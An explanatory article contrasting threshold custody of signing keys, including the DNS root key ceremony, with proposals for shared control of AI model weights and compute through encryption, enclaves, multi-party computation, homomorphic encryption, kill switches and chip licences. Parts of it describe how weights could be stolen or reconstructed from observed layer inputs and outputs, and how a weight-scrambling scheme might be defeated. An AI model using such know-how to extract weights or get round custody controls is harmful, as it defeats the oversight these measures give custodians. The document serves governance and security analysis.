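# Why shared custody of a signing key differs from shared control of AI model weights and compute

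## What is being shared when people share a key, a model or a computing cluster?

Shared custody is an arrangement in which several people or organisations look after something valuable so that none of them can use it alone, as with a bank vault that has two locks. Cryptographers have had a stricter version since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number among several holders. They apply it mainly to signing keys, the short secret numbers used to make digital signatures. More recently, writers on AI governance have proposed similar arrangements for the files that make up an advanced AI model and for the large groups of chips on which such models run. A share in a key gives its holder something quite different from a share in a model or a computing cluster, and those two also differ from each other.

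### A number, a file and a building

Digital signatures work with a pair of keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. The owner uses the signing key to compute a signature on a document, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that document and came from the matching signing key. In the widely used elliptic-curve systems, the owner multiplies a publicly agreed point P on a curve by a secret number n and publishes the result, Q = nP. Computing Q from n is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover n from P and Q. A typical signing key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so a person could copy it onto a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.

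Organisations usually keep a valuable signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs internally and never outputs the key in readable form. The most careful, such as those managing the key at the top of the internet's domain name system, use their key only at key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed and fully recorded.

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called the weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer turns a question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and turns the result into an answer. The largest models have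 hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which is about 31 billion times the size of a 32-byte key but still fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Training a model costs far more than using it. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An estimate in the same study put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. These prices are old, but the gap between them is why someone would want to steal the weights.

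Compute means processing power. AI developers get it from clusters, which are thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, connected by a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years; 12,000 chips running for three months would provide 3,000 chip-years. Planned training runs have since grown. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft scheme for a multinational AI developer, would require permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. A chip that did 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach that threshold, so 100,000 of them running continuously would need just under four months.

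### Three of five

In a t-of-n threshold scheme, any t of the n holders can act together, and fewer than t cannot. A group of t holders is called a quorum. Any n − t + 1 holders form a blocking group, because if they refuse or are unavailable, too few remain to act. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a quorum and a blocking group each have three members.

Four cryptographers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked through a toy version of the mathematics. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, took as the secret a number between 0 and 10, in this case 6. A dealer picks two random numbers, 9 and 8, and forms

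p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x² (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The five holders receive p(1) to p(5), which come to 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. The secret is p(0). Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can recover it. Holders 1, 2 and 3, for instance, compute 3·p(1) − 3·p(2) + p(3) = 3 − 3 + 6 = 6.

Suppose only holders 1 and 2 meet. They can work out that 3·1 − 3·1 cancels, so the secret equals holder 3's number. But that number could be any number from 0 to 10, so they know no more about the secret than before they met, and no amount of computing power would help. Real schemes use the same method with numbers the size of real keys.

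Splitting a signing key into five pieces protects it only until the holders need to sign. They must then either put the key together or find a way to sign without doing so. *draft-hallambaker-threshold-sigs*, a working document for an internet standard, distinguishes several arrangements. In a multi-signature, each holder signs the same document with a separate key, and whoever checks it counts the signatures. In multi-party key release, one private key is stored in encrypted form, and several holders must contribute shares to unlock it. In a threshold signature, the holders each compute with their own share and together produce one ordinary signature, so the whole key need never exist in one place. NIST (2026) invites submissions of this last type of scheme, which computes a cryptographic operation "in a distributed manner" while the key stays split.

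Key release is the easiest arrangement to apply to AI. A group can encrypt a model's weights, split the decryption key among five holders and require three of them to unlock the weights. Once they do, however, some machine has the whole file in readable form, whereas threshold signing doesn't require any machine to have the whole key.

### Where ordinary encryption stops

In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, classifies data as at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) or in use (in the middle of a calculation). Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works well for data at rest and in transit because that data only has to be kept or moved.

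To run a model, the processor has to multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's question, and if the weights are scrambled, the result is nonsense. Special forms of encryption do allow arithmetic on scrambled data, but they are much slower. Ordinarily, the machine decrypts the weights into memory first, and anyone with enough control over that machine can then read them. Official advice has tended not to call for encryption during use. For example, the controls for weights in the deployment phase of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* include encryption at rest and in transit, secure servers and restricted access, but no encryption of weights in use.

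An HSM closes the gap for a signing key by doing the whole calculation inside the device, which is possible because the key is tiny and the calculation is short and always the same. The closest equivalent for larger jobs is an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data inside or alter the data or code. Unlike a typical key-protecting chip, which guards only keys, an enclave can generally run arbitrary programs, including a model.

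Anyone who sends secrets to a remote enclave also needs to know that it really is an enclave. The hardware can show this through attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running and in what configuration. The sender checks the signature, compares the code with what was agreed, and only then releases anything confidential. The signature comes from a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for, so the secrecy of the weights depends partly on the custody of a signing key.

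*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that the software group OpenMined ran with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions went into the same enclave, where the institute could not read the weights and Anthropic could not read the questions. Once both were in place, the evaluation took under two hours. In an earlier demonstration, *Hardware Backed Compute Governance*, the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security set up a lease in which a "borrower" runs a "custodian's" model on the borrower's own machines without direct access to the weights.

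### Authority, capability, capacity

Suppose none of these protections is in place. Who can use each thing, who can copy it, and who can stop it?

| | Signing key | Model weights | Compute cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gives | Authority | Capability | Capacity |
| Who can use it | Whoever knows it, while others still accept its signatures | Whoever has a readable copy and enough chips to run it | Whoever operates the machines |
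| Who can copy it | Anyone who sees it | Anyone who can read the file | Nobody; a rival has to get more chips |
| Who can stop it | The people who check signatures | Nobody who lacks control of every copy | Whoever can cut the power or the network |

A signature has an effect only when something is set up to accept it. A phone installs a signed update because somebody programmed it to check updates against a particular public key. If the phone's maker removes that public key, the signing key becomes useless, even to someone who has stolen it, though the removal does not undo any damage already done. The five holders in a 3-of-5 scheme therefore share authority, meaning a power that other people grant and can withdraw. This gives the system a second line of defence that does not depend on how well the holders guard their shares.

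Decryption keys do not have this second line of defense. Anyone who has both an encrypted file and its key can read the file without anyone else's approval, even after the key has been declared void. Talk of "keyholders" for AI models blurs the difference between signing keys and decryption keys, because the key in those schemes usually unlocks the file that people want.

According to RAND, anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights needs only two other things to use them: compute for inference and the architecture, which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. Keeping a copy is also cheap. *Proof of retention*, a forum post in favour of preserving retired models, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year. By 2024 RAND already counted one case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It also points out that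 guarding particular copies has no value once a developer has published the model, which is one reason publication decisions are so contentious.

Terabytes of model weights are harder to smuggle out than a 32-byte signing key, and RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage to the defender. A large model also needs powerful hardware to run, so someone who copies it onto a laptop cannot use it yet. But they can look for hardware later, and the original custodians have no say in whether they do.

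Compute is useful only while it runs. A cluster can't be sent to someone like a file, and an hour in which it stands idle can't be recovered. Stopping it is simple, at least for one site whose location is known. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked experts in September 2026 about an emergency stop for AI, and Michael Vermeer of RAND said that locally "You literally unplug a cable." But training uses compute to produce a model, and cutting the power doesn't affect a checkpoint (a copy of the weights from some point in training) that the operators have already saved and moved elsewhere.

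### The borrowed ceremony

These distinctions matter in practice because several people are proposing to put advanced AI under the control of several parties at once, and they tend to describe these arrangements in terms of keys. Forethought's plan has nine founding states. It would encrypt the project's weights, give each founder a part, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of them agree, which makes it a 6-of-9 scheme with a blocking group of four. The purpose is to stop the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes, from taking the model. The plan qualifies this part with the words "if technically feasible". It would also give the leadership of every founder access to kill switches in the data centres.

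*d/acc* (2025), an essay in favour of technology that helps defenders more than attackers, applies the idea to chips. If liability rules proved too weak, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only with three out of three signatures, renewed every week, from major international bodies. This is a chip licence, a signed permission without which the chip stops. It turns control of compute back into custody of signing keys, with the chip checking signatures as the phone checks its updates. The scheme works only as long as the chip keeps checking. Mark Nitzberg, a Berkeley researcher, described a similar scheme to Hall with a one-minute interval, and a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in Congress in mid-September 2026.

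All of these look like a key ceremony because a set number of trusted people must meet and agree, but what they authorise differs greatly. When three of five holders approve a signature, they authorise one signature on one document and must meet again for the next. If three holders unlock a model's weights on an ordinary server, they may have approved every later use of that model by anyone who can reach the server, including uses they would have refused. With a weekly chip licence, they approve seven days of any computation on the chips, and the *d/acc* version is designed to authorise either all the machines or none. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists shared control of a model as an unsolved problem and calls for proof-of-concept demonstrations, so the cryptographic method of never assembling the whole secret was still a research topic for model weights at that time.

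## What does a key ceremony guarantee, and how?

Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to turn names such as example.org into network addresses. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a file listing who runs each ending, such as .org or .jp. Anyone who could pass off a forged version of that file could send people to the wrong machines, so its managers have signed it since 2010. Software that checks the signatures stores a public key and rejects root data that it can't trace back to the matching signing key.

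Two organisations share the signing. Verisign, an American company, maintains the file and signs its entries with a key that it replaces every three months. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, has a separate key and uses it only to sign the list of keys in force, including Verisign's. According to CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, ICANN's key is harder to change because all the checking software has to update its stored copy. ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) looks after this key and publishes its records under the older name IANA. Nobody who helps control ICANN's key may also help control Verisign's.

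### Seven people and two safes

PTI keeps the key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use it. A ceremony administrator, who carries out the steps, and an internal witness, who checks them against a script, must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers then each open a safe. One safe contains the HSMs, and the other contains deposit boxes holding the smartcards that switch the HSMs on. Three "crypto officers" from a group of seven must unlock their boxes.

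The crypto officers are volunteers from the wider internet community with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the current quorum as three out of seven, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds that organisers try to have at least four officers present in case one can't complete the job. Each officer's card stays in a sealed bag in a deposit box, and the officer keeps an ordinary metal key. In the original design, described in Schlyter's *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (2010), each box also needs a second key, which the administrator holds. The cards' PIN offers no protection, because every card uses 11223344 and IANA prints that number in its public policy.

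PTI chose these combinations so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude would be below one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of its trusted people are dishonest. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is then about 0.38 per cent. Two people can open each safe, so the chance that both safes have at least one dishonest opener is 0.0975², or 0.95 per cent. If there are two possible administrators and two possible internal witnesses, the chance that both roles include at least one dishonest person is also 0.95 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in three million.

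That multiplication assumes each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful. Four of the seven are staff, and a single instruction from their management could bring in all four. The officers would then be the only obstacle, and the odds would be about one in 270.

The HSM holds the whole key, and the three cards together switch the device on, so the ceremony is not threshold signing. The officers must stay while the device is active, and they preferably switch it off with the cards they didn't need at the start. According to Davies, in *Revised DPS for the Root Zone KSK*, the keyholders suggested this to confirm that the spare cards still work.

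PTI also keeps encrypted backups of the key at both sites. It has split the key that decrypts them among seven other volunteers, called recovery key share holders, and any five of them can rebuild it. Unlike the crypto officers, the share holders keep their shares themselves, in sealed bags in different parts of the world, and must prove once a year that they still have them. A recovery is easier to block than a signing, because it would take only three absent share holders rather than five absent crypto officers.

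### The afternoon of 12 August 2026

Ceremony 62 took place in El Segundo. Its main purpose was to sign the keys for the fourth quarter of 2026, but the group also destroyed two old HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* contains the proposed script, the recording of the live broadcast and the files the ceremony produced.

A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign creates a signing request, a file containing the public keys for the coming quarter, and sends it to IANA over an encrypted connection. On the day, staff carry the file into the room on a USB stick, because neither the HSM nor the laptop that controls it is connected to any outside network. The laptop starts from a read-only disc, and the administrator sets its clock by hand before the ceremony.

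The participants then have to confirm that the file on the stick is the one Verisign sent. The laptop calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, and displays it as a list of 32 words. At a ceremony in 2022 the list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk". A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment the organisers have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while everyone else compares them with the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign. The program writes the signatures to a new file, which goes back to Verisign, usually the next day.

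The published logs for Ceremony 62 show four rounds of signing between 22:01 and 22:17 UTC, about two hours after the scheduled start. One round covered the planned change to a new ICANN key in October. The other three produced fallback signatures for the same quarter, in case the change had to be postponed or reversed.

Anyone can download these logs, the laptop's operating system and its hash, and footage from three audit cameras. The record also includes an annotated copy of the script, on which witnesses initial the steps and note the times. The internal witness must record any departure from the script as an exception. A few members of the public can attend, and an outside auditor is also present.

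### Ninety days in one sitting

PTI divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days, extending the last slot if the quarter is longer than 90 days. The HSM signs a separate list of keys for each slot. Every signature lasts 21 days, so each overlaps with the next. If the quarter begins on day 0, signature number k takes effect on day 10(k − 1) and expires on day 10(k − 1) + 21. For the fourth quarter of 2026 this gives:

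| Slot | Signature takes effect | Signature expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 October | 22 October |
| 2 | 11 October | 1 November |
| 3 | 21 October | 11 November |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 9 | 20 December | 10 January 2027 |

Verisign publishes the right list and signature when each slot begins, and no officer has to travel. The October key change worked the same way. The new key began signing on 11 October, at the start of the second slot, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Three officers had authorised the change 60 days earlier.

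A ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, and PTI designed its emergency plan to fit within those 33 days. If the group opened the safe and found that the key was gone, PTI would have to create a replacement within 48 hours, and operators of checking software would then get at least 30 days to install the new public key. In practice, ceremonies leave more time. Ceremony 62 took place 50 days before 1 October, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* dates the next one to 12 November 2026, which is 50 days before 1 January. If nobody had managed to sign in November, the existing signatures would have lasted another 59 days, until 10 January.

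Signing ahead also means giving permission ahead, because the officers can't take back a signature after handing it over. PTI therefore limits each signature to 21 days, allows none to expire more than 180 days in the future, and keeps unused ones confidential. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, IANA added a rule that lets it prepare signatures further ahead in an emergency, but it must hold these back until they come within the 180-day limit.

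The officers authorise Verisign's keys, but not the root zone entries that Verisign signs with those keys every day. Verisign does this signing without any quorum from ICANN's side, so the officers at an August ceremony can't check whether an entry signed in November is correct.

### Seven properties, and how to check them

The procedure gives ICANN's key seven properties that a group sharing control of something valuable might want. Each comes from a particular step, and outsiders can check some much more easily than others.

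| Property | What provides it | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed creation | Generation of the key at a planned ceremony, inside an HSM | Script, footage and the published public key |
| Confinement in hardware | An HSM that does all the signing and exports the key only in encrypted form, for backup | The device's security certification, its log and the laptop software |
| A quorum for each use | Three of seven smartcards, locked in separate boxes | Footage, and the officers' own reports to the internet community |
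| Outputs that do not reveal the secret | Signatures, from which nobody knows a practical way to work back to the key | The signatures themselves, which anyone can test with the public key |
| Slack before a missed ceremony does harm | Signing at least 33 days ahead, with overlapping signatures | Ceremony dates and the expiry date on each signature |
| Replacement and revocation | Advance publication of a new public key, then withdrawal of the old one | The list of keys in the root zone and IANA's announcements |
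| Witnessed destruction | Erasure of a retired key at the next ceremony at each site | Script, footage and logs |

Outsiders can verify each signature against the public key and read its expiry date to see how much time is left, without trusting anyone who was at the ceremony. They can also see when the key is replaced, because the new public key has to appear in the root zone before software can rely on it.

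Outsiders depend on what people and cameras saw to check the key's creation, the quorum and the key's destruction. This is good evidence of who was present and what they did with the cards, bags and boxes. It would be hard to fake because outside volunteers, a Verisign representative, an auditor and visiting members of the public all watch. It is weaker evidence about the key itself, which nobody in the room ever sees. When the administrator erases a key, for example, the audience sees the command and the device's response.

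Confinement is the hardest property to check because it means showing that a sealed device does not do something. Certification helps. HSMs are tested against FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, though IANA's policy also allows a device whose certification under the newest version is still under review. The laptop software is easier to examine because anyone can download it and compare its hash with the published one.

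### What the cameras cannot see

A complete and accurate recording of a ceremony shows that the group followed its script that day, but it can't prove that nobody has ever made another copy of the key.

When PTI creates a key, it makes two encrypted backups for each site, on smartcards or backup HSMs, and trusted staff carry them to their destinations. IANA can't prove that nobody tampered with a backup on the way, so if staff lose track of even one during distribution, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use.

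That rule protects only new keys. Between ceremonies, PTI protects keys already in service with locks, two-person entry and continuous monitoring. It films and logs access to its facilities but treats its audit trail as confidential, so most outsiders must rely on a yearly audit by an accounting firm. The firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign, although PTI pays for the audit.

Neither the audience nor the auditor can see inside the HSM. If its maker had built in a hidden way to extract the key, or a faulty random number generator that made keys easy to guess, the ceremony would look the same. PTI buys its critical equipment directly from the manufacturer and has it delivered in tamper-evident bags. That makes interference during delivery harder, but it doesn't protect against a fault or back door already present when the device left the factory.

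A key ceremony also depends on the manufacturer continuing to support the hardware security modules (HSMs) that hold the key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that ICANN generated a replacement key in 2023 but retired it because the HSMs holding it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. ICANN then bought HSMs from a different vendor and started again with a new key. The seven crypto officers could not have prevented this, even if all of them had been present and willing.

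PTI's main protection against an unknown copy of the key is its ability to switch to a new one, because every copy of the old key becomes useless once checking software stops accepting its signatures. If PTI suspects someone has stolen the key, it must be able to create and publish an interim public key within 48 hours. Operators around the world then have to install the new public key, and any checking software they fail to update will stop working. Until they remove the old public key, a thief could still use the stolen signing key to forge a list of keys.

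## Can a model be run without anyone holding its weights, as a key can?

Threshold signing would let ICANN stop relying on HSMs that contain its whole key, because the key would stay split even during signing. Researchers have also run language models so that no single machine could read the weights. But those models were about a hundredth the size of the largest ones, and each word of output took minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

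### Signing with a key that stays split

A 2-of-3 version of the earlier toy scheme, again with remainders after division by 11, shows how this works. The secret is 7, the dealer's line is p(x) = 7 + 3x, and holders 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 2 and 5. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 2 and −1 and adding the results, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, with remainder 7. These multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they needn't be secret. Holders 1 and 3 would use 7 and 5 instead.

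Now suppose holders 1 and 2 need 4 times the secret and don't want to put their shares together. Each can do part of the work alone:

- Holder 1 computes 4 × 2 × 10 = 80, which leaves 3.
- Holder 2 computes 4 × (−1) × 2 = −8, which also leaves 3.

The parts add up to 6, and 4 × 7 = 28 also leaves 6. Neither holder had to rebuild the 7. This works because multiplying a sum by 4 gives the same result as multiplying each part by 4 and then adding.

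The toy example isn't yet safe, since anyone who sees the 6 can divide it by 4 and get the secret. Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, avoid this by having the signer pick a new random number k for each document. The signer publishes the curve point kP and hashes it together with the public key and the document to get a number c. The rest of the signature is z = k + c·s, where s is the signing key. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that zP = kP + cQ, where Q = sP is the public key. Nobody can work back from z to s without knowing k.

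Two holders can sign together by each adding a random number of their own. If holder 1 picks 5 and holder 2 picks 9, they announce 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 9 = 12, which leaves 1 when divided by 11. The total is 8 + 1 = 9. A single signer with the key 7, the challenge 4 and the random number 5 + 9 = 14 would get the same answer, because 14 + 4 × 7 = 42, which also leaves 9 when divided by 11.

FROST, a protocol that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, makes this practical with 256-bit numbers. Each holder uses two random numbers and ties them to the document, because with only one, a dishonest holder could combine many simultaneous signing sessions into a forgery. The holders can also do without the dealer, who knows the whole key in the toy example. Each holder instead splits a random secret among the group, and the signing key is the sum of those secrets, which nobody ever computes.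 Signing takes two rounds of short messages. If someone drops out or cheats halfway, the others have to start again.

### Where the trick stops working

Running a neural network also consists mostly of multiplying by secret numbers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, and two holders can split this multiplication as easily as the signers did. For example, a weight of 7 can be split into 10 for one holder and −3 for the other. If the input is 2, they get 20 and −6, which add up to the correct answer, 14.

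Between the matrices, however, the network applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose two holders have 3 and −5 as their parts of an intermediate result. The true value is their sum, −2, so the correct output is 0. If each holder applies ReLU to their own part, they get 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Neither can get the right answer without information about the other's part. Designers can't drop these functions, because a stack of matrices with nothing between them is equivalent to a single matrix.

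If the holders added their parts together before each nonlinear step and applied the function openly, the intermediate values would reveal the weights. Someone who knows that an input of 2 produced an output of 14 knows the weight was 7. Similarly, for a matrix W, if the rows of X are known inputs and the rows of Y are the matching outputs, then XW = Y, and W can be calculated once there are as many independent inputs as W has rows. In common language models that number is between about 1,000 and 8,000, according to *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), so a few long conversations could be enough. An observer of Schnorr signatures can't calculate the key this way, because each new signature adds a new unknown k along with its new equation.

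The holders therefore have to keep the intermediate values split as well, and that spoils even the easy part. When both the weight and the input are in two pieces, their product is

(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂.

Holder 1 can compute the first term and holder 2 the last, but the two in the middle need a number from each.

### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation is the general name for methods that let several parties calculate something together while each sees only random-looking numbers. A standard way to multiply two split numbers uses random numbers prepared in advance. Again with remainders after division by 11, let the weight be 7 and the input 4. The parties already hold shares of two random numbers, 5 and 9, and of their product, 45, which leaves 1. They reveal only the differences 7 − 5 = 2 and 4 − 9 = −5, which is the same as 6. The product is then

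1 + 2 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 61,

which leaves 6, as does 7 × 4 = 28. Each party can calculate its own share of that sum because the 2 and the 6 are now public. They reveal nothing about the weight or the input as long as the parties throw away the random numbers after one use.

Nonlinear steps are harder because the parties must work out whether a hidden number is positive without learning the number. They can convert it into hidden bits and compare those one at a time, which takes many rounds of messages. In a newer method, function secret sharing, each party uses a file prepared in advance, also for one use only, to convert a masked number directly into a share of the answer. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) compares the two methods on a small model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. With drug, protein and weights all secret,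 one prediction needs about 435,000 comparisons. Function secret sharing reduces the rounds from 1,727 to 90 and the data each server sends from 481 megabytes to 41.5.

The number of rounds matters if the parties are institutions in different countries, because each round takes at least as long as a message needs to travel between them. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026), which covers tests with 11 to 63 parties, simulates a long-distance link with a round trip of 40 milliseconds and a capacity of 100 megabits a second. On that link, transit alone would take 69 seconds for 1,727 rounds and 3.6 seconds for 90. Adding parties also slows the computation. On the small networks tested in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds, even with no network delay.

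Language models also need a large amount of data prepared in advance. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers with one graphics processor (GPU) each ran BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million weights that reads text but doesn't write it. Processing 128 tokens took 3.0 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of traffic, plus 37 gigabytes of single-use files prepared beforehand. A million such requests would use up 37 petabytes of these files. Sending the traffic for one request over the 100-megabit link would take more than three minutes.

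Models that write text are slower still. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, reports that PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under multi-party computation. PUMA has three servers hold shares of everything, and it needed about five minutes per token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system running on ordinary processors. It also reports that enclaves, the hardware alternative, add less than 7 per cent to the running time.

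PUMA's figure is for servers that all follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Institutions that distrust one another might also want protection against a partner that sends false numbers, which takes more computation. They would also have to trust one another not to pool their shares, as would the members of any quorum that holds a signing key.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

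Fully homomorphic encryption avoids most of this traffic. The user encrypts a question, a server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the user decrypts the result. The language-model systems described here all use a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate arithmetic and packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. Each multiplication uses up some of the block's capacity for further computation. When that runs out, the server has to refresh the block through an operation called bootstrapping, which it must do a great many times to run a language model. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each bootstrapping operation took about 19 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 chip.

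CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers, so engineers replace each nonlinear function with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, explain why this takes so much computation. For a given accuracy, the degree of the polynomial can grow in proportion to the width of the range. Language models produce a few numbers far larger than the rest, and because the server processes every number in a block the same way, those few lengthen the calculation for all of them. Developers shrink the range by adding a fixed opening to the prompt, which absorbs some of the extreme values, and by rotating the model's internal coordinates to spread large values out.

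The table compares these systems with an ordinary run from *TensorCommitments* (2026), in which a model with 13 billion weights produced 512 tokens in 10.2 seconds. "Reading" means processing a 128-token prompt before the first word of the answer.

| System | Who can read the weights | Weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, one A100 chip (*TensorCommitments*) | The operator | 13 billion | 0.02 seconds per token written |
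| PUMA, three parties (*From Models to Services*) | No single server | 7 billion | About 5 minutes per token written |
| BumbleBee, two parties (*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*) | The model's owner | 7 billion | About 8 minutes per token written |
| Homomorphic, one H100 (Fan and colleagues) | The operator | 8 billion | 366 seconds for reading |
| Homomorphic, one H100 (You and colleagues) | The operator | 8 billion | 94.5 seconds for reading |
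| Homomorphic, eight H100s (You and colleagues) | The operator | 8 billion | 25.3 seconds for reading |
| Homomorphic, GPU (Yu and colleagues) | The operator | 8 billion | Under 100 seconds per token written |

You et al. also cite a reading time of 20 seconds for an earlier system, Sylph, on eight chips of another type. PUMA took about 15,000 times as long per token as the ordinary run, and the homomorphic system took up to 5,000 times as long, though these ratios are rough because the hardware differs from row to row. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a homomorphic run of a model with a trillion weights could take more than three hours per token.

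The second column is the more serious problem for custody of weights. The homomorphic systems hide the user's prompt from the company running the model, but the company keeps the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Hiding them from the company would mean encrypting them too. Each multiplication of a weight by an input would then involve two encrypted numbers, which requires a slow extra step, so running a model under shared custody would probably take longer than the homomorphic times in the table.

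### Who would hold the decryption key?

In these systems only the user holds the decryption key, which makes sense when the secret is the user's prompt. Several institutions that wanted to share custody of a model could instead encrypt its weights under their own key and split the decryption key among themselves. One of them, or an outside company, would run the encrypted model, and a quorum of the institutions would decrypt each answer.

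The method from the toy example works here. CKKS decryption multiplies one part of the encrypted block by the secret key and adds the other part, so each institution can do its portion with its own share. The institutions add small random errors to their contributions to avoid revealing their shares. Nobody would ever have the readable weights, and every use would need a quorum, so this arrangement is closer to a key ceremony than any other in this section.

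Two difficulties would remain even if the calculation were fast. The operator could submit the encrypted weights for decryption and claim they were an answer. Encrypted blocks all look random, so the institutions would need proof that a block came from the agreed calculation, or would have to repeat the calculation themselves and compare results. They would also have to help decrypt every answer to every user. Three officers in El Segundo can authorise a quarter's signatures in one afternoon, but the custodians of a busy model would need automatic systems to approve requests around the clock, which would leave the decisions to those systems.

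### Pieces that stop fitting together

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each participant see part of a model but is meant to stop anyone from collecting all of it. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, which wants large groups of strangers to train and run models over the internet and share the income. They split the model into consecutive stages. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and each machine passes its results to one that holds the next stage. A dishonest participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every stage.

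To prevent this, neighbouring machines keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, for a product of 30. The machines agree on a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and gets 12, the second divides by 2 and gets 2.5, and the product is still 30. Later they pick 4, and the weights become 48 and 0.625. A thief who took 12 from the earlier pair and 0.625 from the later one would get a product of 7.5 instead of 30. The real system uses random matrices with thousands of rows instead of single numbers, and the machines delete each matrix after using it.

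Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.01. Rounding errors ruined the models at lower precision, but keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk fixed that. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3 per cent, and increased traffic by 0.1 per cent and memory use by 10 per cent. Long and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and the final error was almost the same with and without the changes.

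They then simulated a theft by joining stages of the 1-billion-weight model taken from different times. The result performed about as badly as an untrained model. Training it further to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80 per cent. That might deter an individual, but an institution that could afford to train the model itself would still save computing by stealing it.

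A faster attack uses the equation from the linear layer. If the thief sees the same input pass through a stage at two different times, the two results differ only by the accumulated changes, so the thief can solve for them. Long and colleagues argue that identical inputs rarely recur and that checks on each machine's output would catch a thief who forced a repeat.

The protection rests on the thief controlling a small share of the machines. Let p be that share, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of times the weights change. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success as

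(T − 2)(3pR)^S

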